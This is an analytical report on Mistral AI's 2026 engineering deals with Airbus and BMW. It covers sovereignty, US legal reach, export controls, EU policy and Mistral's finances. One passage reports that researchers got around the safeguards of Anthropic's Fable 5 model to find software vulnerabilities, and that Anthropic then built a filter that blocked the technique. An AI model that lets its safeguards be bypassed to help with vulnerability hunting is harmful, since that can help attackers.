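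- Together they will publish benchmarks and open datasets for physics models, and use them to check automated routes from a computer drawing to a simulation.
- They will also test AI agents on mechanical engineering and chip design. The tests will measure whether an agent completes a long task correctly, how long it takes and how much computing it uses.

In the plan, Large 4 is the language model that operates the engineering tools. It was trained on Nvidia processors, according to the announcement, which doesn't describe any joint design of the model. Mistral and Nvidia did develop an earlier model together, Mistral NeMo, and are now working on a new base model through the Nemotron Coalition.

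The agreement makes Mistral more dependent on Nvidia, mainly in physics AI. Programs written with Warp can run on ordinary processors, but the only graphics processors they can use are Nvidia's. Mistral would have to rewrite any physics software it builds with Warp to use another company's hardware or its own. The finished surrogates are easier to move to other hardware because they consist mostly of parameters. A carmaker could probably run Crashtral on AMD processors after some work, while Mistral kept using Nvidia's to train the next version.

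The benchmarks and datasets could reduce dependence. A manufacturer could use them to compare Mistral with its competitors, and a university could train a rival model without paying for thousands of simulations. But Nvidia also develops crash surrogates, including GeoTransolver, so Mistral and Nvidia will be setting the tests for a field in which they both sell products. If the running times are measured only on Nvidia hardware, customers also won't be able to tell from the results whether a cheaper chip would be good enough. Customers should want some of the test crashes to come from outside both companies and to stay secret until the models have made their predictions.

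The agreement still makes sense for Mistral. A company with tens of megawatts of capacity can't wait three years for its own chip, and faster simulation would help Mistral produce more of the crash data that Crashtral lacks. But the agreement will make switching away from Nvidia harder in 2029 than it is now.

### Who should get France's cheap electricity

Data centres also need power, and Mensch wants France to favour European companies when it decides who gets it. He made the case on 17 June to government leaders and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, at a lunch during the G7 summit in Évian. His speech became widely known in July, after Marzolf and Herrero (2026) described it in *France's edge in AI race is cheap energy*. They reported that French presidential candidates from the Greens to the far-right National Rally support some kind of preferential access for European companies.

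Mensch argues that if France sells cheap electricity to American companies, they can use it to run AI and sell the results back at far higher prices (Chang, 2026, *Mistral AI urges France to reserve cheap power for European AI firms*). He told members of parliament that a gigawatt of AI capacity could bring in about $20 billion a year. Running it continuously for a year takes 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about €610 million at an assumed price of €70 per megawatt-hour. The AI company would take in nearly 30 times as much as the electricity producer.

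But much of that $20 billion would leave Europe even if Mistral earned it. By Mensch's figures, the investment comes to $10 billion a year for five years, and a large part of it would pay for Nvidia's processors. Cheap power seems to be only a small advantage, and it matters less than getting enough power in the right place. On the same figures, a company paying twice as much for electricity would have total costs only about 7 percent higher.

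Mensch told the inquiry on 12 May that France has an average surplus of about 9 GW (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). Mistral's 44 MW is half a percent of that, and even its full gigawatt would take only a ninth. For now, money and chips limit Mistral more than France's electricity supply does. Mensch worries that in the next few years American companies could sign contracts for the surplus before European ones can afford to. He also predicts that AI will need another 40 GW in France within five years. If he is right, the surplus would cover less than a quarter of that demand, and France would have to build much more generating capacity regardless of which companies got the surplus.

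The Journal du Net opinion piece *IA : la bataille de la souveraineté se jouera-t-elle d'abord sur l'électricité ?* (June 2026) argued that France generates enough electricity but that the grid can't deliver it where AI companies need it. A law reserving electricity for European companies would do little to fix this unless it also moved them up the queue for grid connections. Renting space on an existing campus, as Mistral is doing at Les Ulis, is one way to avoid the queue.

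The proposal also conflicts with France's policy of using nuclear power to attract AI investment from anywhere. World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity* describes a 1 GW site that the cloud company Fluidstack plans to build with the French government's support. Its first phase would hold about 500,000 chips. Projects like this bring construction work and give the state-owned EDF a steady buyer. If France turned them away to reserve power for European AI companies, it would lose that income now, and those companies may not grow fast enough to use the power. France also exports much of its surplus electricity, so keeping it for AI could raise prices in neighbouring countries. European rules on equal access to the grid and on state aid would make an outright preference by nationality hard to defend.

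Even defining which computing counts as European would be difficult. Under the July agreement, Microsoft will use some of Mistral's processors. If any of them are in France, electricity reserved for a European company would run an American company's services, although Mistral would keep part of the revenue, as Mensch wants. A condition based on what a data centre offers, such as a share of its capacity for European users, would be easier to enforce than one based on who owns it.

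## How much European control the deals provide

It is just as hard to say how much European control the Airbus and BMW deals provide, because people use "digital sovereignty" to mean several kinds of control. A company may care about where its data is, which countries' courts and officials can give orders to its supplier, who holds the model's weights, who can cut off the service, and who makes the hardware.

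A company can have one kind of control without the others. If a carmaker uses a French model on an American company's servers in Frankfurt, its data stays in Europe but the American company holds it. If it runs an open-weight Chinese model on its own isolated machines, no foreign company can read the data or switch the model off.

### Control in each deal

Airbus can run Mistral's models in its own buildings or on a trusted cloud such as Scaleway, so each has its own column.

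| | Airbus, on its own premises | Airbus, on Scaleway | BMW's crash model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the data | Airbus's buildings | Scaleway's European data centres | Not disclosed |
| Main authorities over the supplier | French and EU | French and EU | French and EU for Mistral, unknown for any cloud host |
| Holder of the weights | Airbus | Airbus or Scaleway, depending on the service | Not disclosed |
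| Who could stop the model | Airbus | Airbus or Scaleway | Not disclosed |
| Maker of the processors | Probably Nvidia | Mostly Nvidia | Probably Nvidia |

Airbus has the most control when it runs a model on its own isolated network, where Mistral can't switch it off. Mistral could still withhold updates, and if the licence ended, Airbus might lose the right to use a proprietary model. If the model runs on Scaleway, Airbus relies on that company to keep the service running, although it could move the model elsewhere if it had its own copy of the weights.

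The agreement allows this control but doesn't guarantee it. Airbus can also deploy the models "wherever it makes sense", and Mistral sells some of them through American clouds. If an Airbus team used one there, an American company would be hosting the European model.

Control can also be European without belonging to Airbus. The French government decides on exports of French military technology. If Airbus sold a surveillance drone containing a Mistral model to a country outside the EU, the French government might have a say in the sale even if Airbus had built the drone in Germany.

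Most of these questions remain unanswered for BMW. Auffray reported that the carmaker is building the crash model into its own systems, which suggests that BMW will at least run it there. Training may happen elsewhere, and neither company has said whose data centre holds the crash files during training.

### How the companies and the press described the deals

In May, Airbus (2026) promised to meet "strict security and sovereignty requirements", including in military work. The following month, Airbus (2026) said that sovereignty means operating without outside interruptions, protecting its data from foreign laws, keeping costs predictable, depending less on single suppliers and helping to develop critical European technology. These aims can conflict, because a five-year contract with Mistral makes costs more predictable but ties Airbus to one supplier.

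Airbus prioritizes sovereign products for military uses and critical intellectual property. For other uses, it weighs sovereignty against quality and security.

BMW's announcement doesn't mention sovereignty. In it, Fischer quotes Franz Decker, BMW's chief information officer, who calls industrial data "a key factor in translating artificial intelligence into value creation". BMW Group's *AI in crash simulations* similarly argues that a specialised model will have expertise a general one lacks. The two companies' businesses probably explain the difference. Governments buy Airbus's military products and can set conditions on who handles the data, while few car buyers ask where BMW trains its AI.

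Mistral AI's *Hallo, Deutschland!* (2026), which announced an office in Munich in September, names BMW as a partner in Germany. It calls Mistral's technology "genuinely sovereign" because customers get the model weights and run the models on their own infrastructure, with no data leaving the organisation. But Mistral also runs models for customers on its own servers, and the announcement doesn't say which arrangement BMW chose.

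In the press, Hajdari connected the Airbus deal with unease about American suppliers, but described BMW's as part of a broader push by European manufacturers to use AI in design and production. This matches the companies' own explanations. Großwald's *Airbus Partners With Mistral AI for Sovereign Models* (2026), from a defence newsletter, went further, comparing the Airbus deal with European governments' decisions not to buy American rocket launchers and air defence systems. According to the article, Airbus gave up some capability for control over access, data and supply.

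Mistral's language models are well behind the best American ones, so there is a real trade-off. But the choice was less exclusive than the comparison with air defence implies. Airbus can use Mistral for secret work and an American model for everything else, whereas a country that buys one air defence system may not be able to afford a second.

### What an American court can order

The legal worry about American suppliers comes mainly from the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets US authorities compel American companies to hand over data stored anywhere in the world, as The Deep Dive (2025) explained in an article on Airbus's search for a European cloud. If a European manufacturer kept its files with Microsoft, a demand for their contents would usually go like this:

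1. A prosecutor persuades an American judge that the files probably contain evidence of a crime, and the judge issues a warrant.
2. The prosecutor serves the warrant on Microsoft, not on the manufacturer. The court can forbid Microsoft to tell its customer.
3. Microsoft has to hand over whatever is in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the server is in Dublin or Frankfurt.
4. Microsoft can ask the court to cancel the order because it conflicts with foreign law. The act provides a special procedure for this, but only for countries that have signed an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have done so, while the EU was still negotiating in 2025.

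Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate hearing in 2025 that the company must comply with valid US orders wherever the data is stored. The Irish Times' *Airbus digital contract award highlights risks for Irish tech sector* (2026) raised the same issue for Dublin, where American companies have large data centres.

The act is limited to criminal investigations and doesn't let officials browse a European company's files. Intelligence agencies have used a different law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers surveillance of foreigners abroad and doesn't require a warrant for each target. That law is arguably the greater worry for a defence company.

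Choosing a European supplier doesn't remove the risk entirely. A European provider that does enough business in the United States can fall under the jurisdiction of American courts and receive an order too, and Mistral has an office in California. Prosecutors could also demand documents directly from Airbus, which assembles airliners in Alabama, or BMW, which builds cars in South Carolina. The manufacturer would then at least know about the demand and could contest it with its own lawyers.

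Encryption can protect stored files. If BMW encrypted its crash results before uploading them and kept the keys, the cloud company could hand over only scrambled data, and the CLOUD Act doesn't require a provider to decrypt what it can't read. Encryption is much harder to use with AI, because the model needs a readable file to analyse. Some processors can keep data encrypted in memory and release the key only to approved software, but the customer then has to trust the processor's maker, which is usually American too.

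On-premises use is a simpler way to protect Airbus's data. If Mistral never receives Airbus's files, it can hand over only the usage data or support requests that Airbus sends it. The same is true of an American supplier. In 2025 BWI, the IT company of the German armed forces, chose an air-gapped version of Google's cloud, so the German military has decided that isolation can make an American product acceptable. For its military work, Airbus needs a model it can isolate, but the model doesn't have to be European.

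American cloud companies have also set up separate European services. ITPro's *Airbus announces cloud deal with Scaleway in digital sovereignty push* mentions Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which Amazon describes as fully independent and located entirely within the EU. That separation could keep the service running if its connection to the United States failed. But its parent company is American, so it may still fall under American jurisdiction.

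### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Encryption does not help if a supplier has to stop the service. In June 2026 the American government showed that it could force a supplier to stop offering an AI model almost immediately.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put both models under export controls in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreigner access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

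The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested other models and found that less capable ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

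The order's scope surprised lawyers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

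A court might eventually have agreed, but a factory that depended on the model would have stopped long before the ruling. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) concluded that companies now had another reason to use several AI suppliers.

The practical damage in Europe was probably small. A week into the suspension, Shamir (2026) argued in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that other models could do most of the same work and that Anthropic would probably get permission to restore access, which it later did. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the suspension, so hardly anyone had built it into their work. Losing a model that a company had used for two years to draft maintenance manuals would be much more disruptive, because the company would have to repeat its tests on the replacement.

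The order didn't apply to Mistral's models, so Airbus could have kept using them on its own computers or on Scaleway. An American model that Airbus had already installed on an isolated network would probably have kept working too, since running a copy isn't an export. But updates and technical help from the supplier might have needed a licence.

A European company can replace a writing assistant fairly easily, but it may have no equal substitute for the best tool for finding holes in its own software. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5, the cybersecurity model, again. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still working with officials to extend that access to international partners. Shamir notes that the EU had waited about two months for an earlier Mythos model that American organisations already had.

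### American rules on chips in European data centres

The US government has less immediate power over hardware. If it stopped sales of Nvidia processors to Europe, those already in Mistral's data centres would keep running, and shortages would develop gradually as Mistral tried to add or replace processors.

But American rules still apply to the chips after they are sold. On 15 November the US government announced a rule meant to stop customers from getting around its restrictions by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect four days later.

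The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. A later change in how the chips are used can also require a licence.

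This shouldn't affect Mistral's work for Airbus or BMW, because neither has its headquarters in a restricted country. But if Mistral wanted to rent a thousand processors near Paris to a Chinese carmaker, it might need permission from the US government. Airbus said in June that its trusted cloud would "guarantee total immunity" from foreign laws, which is too strong a claim for any data centre full of American chips. Scaleway can protect the data well, but its hardware is still subject to American conditions.

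The same rule formally removed a control on AI model weights that the previous administration introduced in January 2025. The government had already said it wouldn't enforce this control. The June order shows that the government can restrict a model by other means.

### The American suppliers that Airbus and BMW keep

Airbus has moved further from American suppliers in cloud computing than in AI. The first 70 applications it is transferring to Scaleway currently run on Amazon Web Services (AWS). They are among about 900 that Airbus needs to keep operating in an emergency. The Next Web's *Airbus moves critical apps off AWS to a French cloud* (2026) reports that they include software for manufacturing, customer relations and managing aircraft designs.

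Airbus made protection from foreign law one of its conditions. Catherine Jestin, its chief digital officer, told reporters that the company's legal requirements covered "the much-discussed protection against the kill switch", according to Marchandon and Lo Nostro. The tender was worth more than €50 million over up to ten years. A final contract near that figure would average about €5 million a year over ten years, which is very little for a company with annual revenue above €70 billion.

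Even so, AWS will continue to host Airbus's technical customer support and its Skywise platform, which collects and analyses aviation data. Airbus also still uses Microsoft and Google for office software and buys business software from Salesforce, Coupa and Workday, according to it-daily's *Airbus Moves Critical IT Systems from U.S. Hyperscaler to Europe* (2026). Scaleway (2026) says the contract "complements" Airbus's existing clouds.

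Airbus is also adding Mistral to its existing suppliers. It said in June that Mistral would complement its partnership with Google for "everyday AI", and it has not named any American AI supplier that Mistral replaced. This is sensible as long as employees keep their work on the two systems separate. If an engineer summarises a confidential Mistral analysis in an email on Google's servers, American authorities could again use a warrant to obtain that information.

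BMW has worked with American technology companies for years. In 2020 it announced that it would move data from across its business to AWS, and in 2023 it chose AWS for its next automated driving platform. It has also used Amazon's Alexa technology for its in-car voice assistant. BMW hasn't described the Mistral project as part of any plan to leave these suppliers, so Mistral looks like an additional specialist supplier rather than a replacement.

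Scaleway seems to have won the contract on the merits of its bid as well as for being European. Jestin praised its technical proposal and said its price was competitive with the large American clouds. Scaleway also promised Airbus a say in its future products, much as Mistral did. The year before, Airbus had doubted that any European provider was big enough, so the contract is a good sign for European suppliers, even though Airbus still uses most of its American ones.

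### Mensch's argument against closed models

Four days after Fable 5 returned, *Mistral CEO* (Stan, 2026) reported on a LinkedIn post in which Mensch urged companies to abandon closed models. He argued that suppliers of these models were forcing customers to let them keep data, which gave the suppliers "immense leverage". He wrote that when a company connects a closed model to its internal information, the supplier can learn from that information and later compete with its most successful customers.

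Stan found some basis for the claims about data retention and competition, but no evidence that suppliers use customers' information to choose whom to compete with. Stan also pointed out that the post advertised Mistral's Studio and Forge products.

Mensch could be right even though he has an interest in the answer. A supplier that alone holds a model's weights can raise the price or withdraw an old version, and a company that has built its work around the model may have to accept this. But companies can already get contracts that restrict what a supplier does with their data. Mistral's standard terms allow it to train on some customer data, so a customer using Mistral's servers has as much reason to read the contract carefully as it would with an American supplier.

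The argument also leaves out a company's dependence on its supplier's expertise. If BMW held the weights of its crash model but only Mistral's engineers knew how to retrain it, Mistral would have considerable leverage too. BMW could reduce that leverage by training its own staff and keeping the code and test cases.

### European rules on cloud, AI and procurement

American companies dominate the cloud infrastructure market that European rules might change. According to the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025), AWS had 30 percent of the world market in 2025, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent, with similar shares in Europe.

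ITPro reports that the European Commission chose Scaleway, Mistral and three other companies for a €180 million contract for sovereign cloud services. For this tender, the Commission published a framework in October 2025 that grades services on criteria such as which laws apply to them, who operates them and where their components come from. These grades are more useful than a simple "European" label because a buyer can see, for example, that a service does well on data protection but badly on hardware.

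In June 2026, after several delays, the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand European computing capacity. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the text before it becomes law, which usually takes more than a year. Member states have disagreed over similar questions before. Early drafts of an EU security certificate for cloud services would have reserved the highest level for providers not subject to foreign law, as France wanted, but a 2024 draft dropped this condition.

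Public procurement rules affect Airbus through its government customers, though they don't govern what private companies such as Airbus and BMW buy. Under SAFE, the EU's €150 billion programme of defence loans, no more than 35 percent of the cost of a product's components can come from outside the EU and a few partner countries. For complex products, including military AI, the manufacturer must also be able to change the design without restrictions from other countries. Airbus could have trouble meeting that condition with a system built around a closed American model, while access to Mistral's weights would make it easier.

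The EU's Data Act is more relevant to BMW. Since September 2025 it has required cloud providers to take measures against foreign government access to industrial data, such as crash simulations, where that access would break European law. An American provider that received a warrant could face conflicting obligations, and BMW couldn't be sure which it would obey. From January 2027 the act also bans charges for switching cloud providers, which would make it cheaper to leave either an American or a European cloud.

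Airbus and Mistral are trying to influence these policies together through the European Tech Creators, a lobby group that also includes ASML, Ericsson, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* describes a meeting at which Mensch, Airbus chief executive Guillaume Faury and others asked Commission president Ursula von der Leyen for fewer rules and easier mergers. The request for fewer rules is hard to reconcile with measures to favour European suppliers, which would add rules for buyers.

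### Should Europe build its own frontier models?

The June suspension strengthened calls for European AI. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, called the suspension "another wake-up call", according to Brookings. By autumn, however, some European leaders were saying Europe should stop competing to build frontier models, the most capable general models.

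Mensch replied on 15 October with an essay, "Build or surrender". He argued that the owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). He said Europe had made the same mistake with the internet and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. Five days later he warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building frontier models.

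Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, agreed. He said that software companies already spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries, and that without European models this money goes to the United States.

Von der Leyen and the head of Legora, which sells AI tools to lawyers, argued that Europe would gain more from using frontier AI than from building it. Their best argument is cost. Shamir points out that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and in June its models still didn't match those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral, by comparison, raised €3 billion in September. A manufacturer that waited for a European model to catch up could go years without improvements its competitors already had.

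Executives on both sides have a commercial interest. Mistral and DeepL build models, while a company like Legora benefits from cheap access to the best ones, whoever makes them. The two sides disagree mostly about how reliable that access will be. If suspensions last nineteen days and happen every few years, buying is clearly cheaper than building. If the US government starts to reserve the best American models for American companies, Europe won't be able to build replacements quickly.

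Shamir recommends building European models and computing capacity while also making agreements with American developers. Open models also give Europe a fallback, since nobody can withdraw a copy that a company has already downloaded. But most of the best ones are Chinese, and their developers could stop publishing new versions.

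## What the deals are worth to Mistral

Mistral can't pay for better models and more data centres out of its current sales, so it needs large customers such as Airbus and BMW. Neither has said how much it pays. Mistral launched its industrial engineering product without giving contract values or a revenue target for it, according to The Next Web.

### A rough idea of the price

One large French contract for Mistral's software does have a public price, and ActuIA used it as a benchmark. Caisse des Dépôts arranged the contract for 19 organisations, including the postal service. They can spend up to €140 million before tax over at most four years. The contract starts with 40,000 licences and could grow to 100,000 users.

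If they spend the full amount, it comes to €35 million a year, or €350 for each of 100,000 users. That is somewhat more than the public price of Mistral's Vibe assistant for teams, which VentureBeat (2026) gave as $24.99 a month, or about $300 a year. But Mistral will receive only part of the money, because two IT services companies, Sopra Steria and Computacenter, won the contract and supply Mistral's software under it.

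An Airbus contract of the same size would provide 3.5 percent of the €1 billion in revenue that Mistral wants this year. The actual share could be several times higher, because Airbus gets every Mistral product and access to researchers, or much lower if few Airbus employees use the products.

BMW's crash project serves a small group of specialists, so what BMW pays can't be estimated from the price of office licences. If ten Mistral engineers worked on it full-time and each cost €200,000 a year, BMW would have to pay €2 million a year just to cover them. A project of that size could matter a great deal to Mistral's research but hardly affect its sales.

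### Licences, computing capacity and engineers

Mistral sells industrial customers three things, and each has different costs.

Once a model exists, a licence is the most profitable thing for Mistral to sell, because another copy costs it almost nothing. Most customers run the models themselves, so they also pay for the processors and electricity. Contrary Research, which analyses private companies, contrasted this with Anthropic, which it said had spent $5.6 billion to bring in about $1 billion as of 2024. But Mistral still has to pay for training, and customers will stop renewing their licences if its models fall too far behind competitors' models.

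To sell computing capacity, by contrast, Mistral has to buy the processors first and earn the money back over years. A processor that costs about $60,000 and lasts five years works out at $1.37 for every hour of its life, before interest and electricity. If customers use it only half the time, the cost per hour of use doubles to $2.74.

Large advance orders, such as Microsoft's multibillion-dollar commitment in July, reduce this risk. That deal did not include a new stake in Mistral, according to Dastin's *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, and Mensch declined to give details. If the deal were worth $2 billion over five years, it would bring in $400 million a year, about as much as Mistral's annualised revenue in February.

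Microsoft and Mistral (2026) say they will also look for customers together and that Microsoft's platforms will offer Mistral's models. BTW Media pointed out that Microsoft, which is buying Mistral's capacity, will therefore also control an important route to Mistral's customers. It added that the partnership doesn't prove Mistral can keep its processors busy at attractive margins.

Custom engineering needs little upfront investment, but every project takes up skilled people. CFi.CN's *Mistral AI估值飙至231亿美元 收入暴增20倍* (2026) compared Mistral to Palantir, an American data analysis company known for sending its engineers to work inside customers' organisations. The article cited a post in which Mensch said that most of Mistral's revenue came from installing models and agent systems for businesses and from helping them train models on their own data. If so, many of the sales that Mistral reports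 as software include engineers' time.

### Revenue and the €1 billion target

Companies describe their sales in several ways, and the figures differ widely for a fast-growing company. In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer signs a five-year contract on 1 October for €1 million a month.

- The signed contract value is €60 million, the total over five years.
- The annualised revenue is €12 million, which is the current month's revenue multiplied by 12. Annual recurring revenue is similar but counts only subscriptions and other repeating payments.
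- The recognised revenue for that calendar year is €3 million, covering the three months in which Mistral delivered the service.

All three numbers are correct, but only the last appears as sales in that year's accounts. For example, in 2025 The Decoder's *Europe's Mistral AI likely surpasses $100 million in sales amid global growth* cited a Financial Times report that Mistral's annual sales had probably passed $100 million, while its recently signed contracts were worth several hundred million.

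| Date | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $20 million | Annualised revenue |
| During 2025 | Probably above $100 million | Annual sales |
| September 2025 | €300 million | Annual recurring revenue |
| February 2026 | Above $400 million | Annualised revenue |
| End of 2026 | $1 billion | Target for annual recurring revenue |
| Whole of 2026 | €1 billion or more | Target for revenue |

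The February 2026 figure, which The Decoder took from Mensch's interview with the Financial Times, is the latest Mistral has made public. It is twenty times the figure from a year earlier. Mensch told Fortune (2025) that revenue rose 25-fold in the year to March 2025, but he wouldn't give the amounts. Together, the two statements imply that Mistral was earning at a rate of about $800,000 a year in early 2024.

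Growth seems to have slowed since. Maddyness reported €300 million for September 2025, or about $350 million, so "above $400 million" five months later could mean an increase of as little as 14 percent. But the February figure is a minimum, and Mistral may have calculated the two figures differently.

The two targets for 2026 also look alike but are far apart. Suppose annualised revenue was $400 million at the start of the year and grows at a steady percentage rate. The revenue for the whole year is then

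(end − start) / ln(end / start)

If Mistral's annualised revenue grows at a constant rate from $400 million at the start of 2026 to $1 billion on 31 December, its revenue for the year will be about $655 million (600 / ln(2.5), in millions). To reach €1 billion (about $1.17 billion) in revenue for the year, it would have to finish at an annualised rate of roughly $2.6 billion.

Mensch gave the harder target at Davos in January, as TelecomLive's *French AI firm Mistral expects $1.2 billion in 2026 revenue* (2026) reported, and repeated it to Bloomberg on the day of the summit. The latest available figure is from February, so outsiders can't tell whether Mistral is close to the target. A large payment for computing capacity could make up much of the difference, but ordinary growth in licences probably couldn't.

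Mistral also needs bigger contracts. It had more than 100 business customers in February and more than 125 in September. Dividing €1 billion among 125 customers gives an average of €8 million, so a customer like Airbus is worth more to Mistral than dozens of small ones.

Even if Mistral meets its target, it will be much smaller than its American rivals. OpenAI took in about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly five times what Mistral hopes to take in all year, according to a report by The Information that Berthelot and Mackenzie cited. A customer the size of Airbus therefore matters far more to Mistral than it would to OpenAI, which gives Mistral good reason to let Airbus have a say in its product plans.

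### Investors, lenders and a €21 billion valuation

Investors have given Mistral far more money than customers have. In September 2025 ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11 percent of Mistral, as part of a €1.7 billion round that valued the company at €11.7 billion.

A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion in a round led by Samsung. Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026) put the new valuation at €21.3 billion. Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) repeated the company's statement that no European technology firm had raised more in a share sale.

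Excluding the €3 billion in new cash, investors valued Mistral at €18.3 billion, 56 percent more than a year before. Press reports said the valuation had nearly doubled, which overstates the early investors' gains because the €21.3 billion total includes the new cash. ASML's original shares would be worth about €2 billion on paper, or somewhat less if Mistral issued other new shares between the two rounds. ASML also invested in the new round but did not disclose the amount. It would have needed to invest about €330 million to keep its 11 percent stake.

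Samsung led the round, with the investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leads. The European Commission set up the fund of about €5 billion so that large technology companies wouldn't have to raise money abroad, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* also lists Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the French state bank Bpifrance and BNP Paribas as investors. Luxembourg and funds managed by BlackRock joined in September. Microsoft is also a shareholder.

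Stanciuc thinks it matters that manufacturers, not software investors, led the last two rounds. ASML and Samsung know what engineering software is worth to a factory, so their investment is a better sign of demand than a venture fund's. They may also want a say in how an important supplier develops, which would be a reason to invest even if they expected only a modest profit.

The $830 million that Mistral raised in March 2026 for its Nvidia processors is a loan, which it must repay whether or not customers fill the Bruyères-le-Châtel site. Seven banks provided the money. At least four of them, BNP Paribas, HSBC, Bpifrance and La Banque Postale, also use Mistral's products or can buy them through the Caisse des Dépôts contract. Because Mistral's lenders, investors and customers overlap, it could lose both sales and funding if several of these organisations lost confidence at once.

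Mensch told Berthelot and Mackenzie that he expected Mistral's capital spending to be about €10 billion over the next few years, far more than the roughly €3.7 billion from the March loan and the September round. Mistral will also have to grow a lot to justify its €21.3 billion valuation, which is 21 times the revenue it is aiming for this year and about 60 times its annualised revenue in February.

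### How many of the contracts are firm

ActuIA headlined its article on the summit "Concrete Contracts Remain Sparse". It acknowledged that the agreements with EDF, Airbus and BMW made Mistral more credible as an industrial supplier. But it complained that the companies had described the work without giving contract volumes, a timetable or financial commitments, so nobody could estimate the revenue.

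Companies often keep prices secret, and a supplier negotiating with Stellantis doesn't want to publish what BMW pays, so secrecy alone is weak evidence that a contract is small. But secrecy also lets a company announce a free trial in the same terms as a €100 million order. Later announcements therefore need sorting by what the customer has to pay.

| Agreement | Has the customer committed to buy? |
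|---|---|
| Airbus licences, May | Yes, but the minimum spending is unknown |
| BMW crash project, May | Not established |
| EDF, May | Probably, under a signed five-year agreement |
| Microsoft's use of capacity, July | Yes, for billions of dollars |
| Five buyers of future capacity, August | Yes, for about five years with no early exit |
| ESA letter of intent, September | No |
| Munich hub, September | No, this is Mistral's own spending |
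| "Ten leaders" in industry, December | Unknown |

The European Space Agency (ESA) and Mistral signed their letter of intent on 16 September, setting up a framework for "exploring" AI in Earth observation, engineering and training (ESA, 2026). ESA did not announce an order, and the letter doesn't oblige it to place one. A purchase is quite possible, though, because ESA already has an engineering assistant called Orbit from its earlier work with Mistral.

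The Munich hub, which Mistral opened on 28 September, is a better sign for the BMW project than for revenue. Mistral is putting physics AI researchers and engineers there and working with BMW on crash simulations, so that project was still active four months after the summit. It is also working with Siemens Energy, which makes turbines and grid equipment. A separate research partnership with the Technical University of Munich will combine wind tunnel measurements with simulations to predict a car's aerodynamics in real time. All of this work is a current expense for Mistral that may win it customers later.

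In December, Mistral AI wrote that "ten leaders" in the automotive, aerospace, semiconductor and manufacturing industries had chosen it as a partner for engineering AI in 2026. It said they included five of Europe's ten largest industrial companies, but it did not name the ten partners or explain what counted as choosing. Airbus, BMW, ASML and Siemens Energy are probably among them. Stellantis is only evaluating Crashtral, and Tata Motors is exploring a collaboration. Ten is not a surprising number if Mistral counts companies at that stage, but it is a very good result for a product launched in May if all ten are paying for several years of work.

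ActuIA's criticism has therefore held up better for engineering than for the rest of the business. The firmest commitments since the summit are for computing capacity, but The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* notes that Mistral has not published the amounts, prices or delivery dates for the August agreements. Airbus is the only customer with a publicly known licence deal that covers engineering and design. Its later cybersecurity agreement with Mistral suggests that it is finding more uses for the models, though Airbus still listed simulation only as a possibility.

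But a small first contract can grow. The language model system in the corporate and institutional division of BNP Paribas, Mistral's first customer, had 65,000 users by May 2026, according to VentureBeat.

### Competitors for engineering customers

Engineers already spend a lot on simulation software, though Mensch called them underserved. The companies that sell this software are much larger than Mistral. Synopsys bought Ansys, which makes the crash solver LS-DYNA, for about $35 billion in 2025. Siemens bought Altair for about $10 billion the same year. Dassault Systèmes sells Abaqus, which BMW has used for its crash simulations.

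Ansys and Altair were selling tools that train neural surrogates on a customer's old simulations before Mistral bought Emmi AI. Their strongest advantage is that engineers already use the two companies' solvers all day, and a surrogate built into familiar software is easier to adopt than one that needs a new supplier, file conversions and a new contract. But a carmaker that replaces many of its simulations with predictions may need fewer solver licences, so Ansys and Altair have a reason to move slowly, while Mistral has no solver sales to protect.

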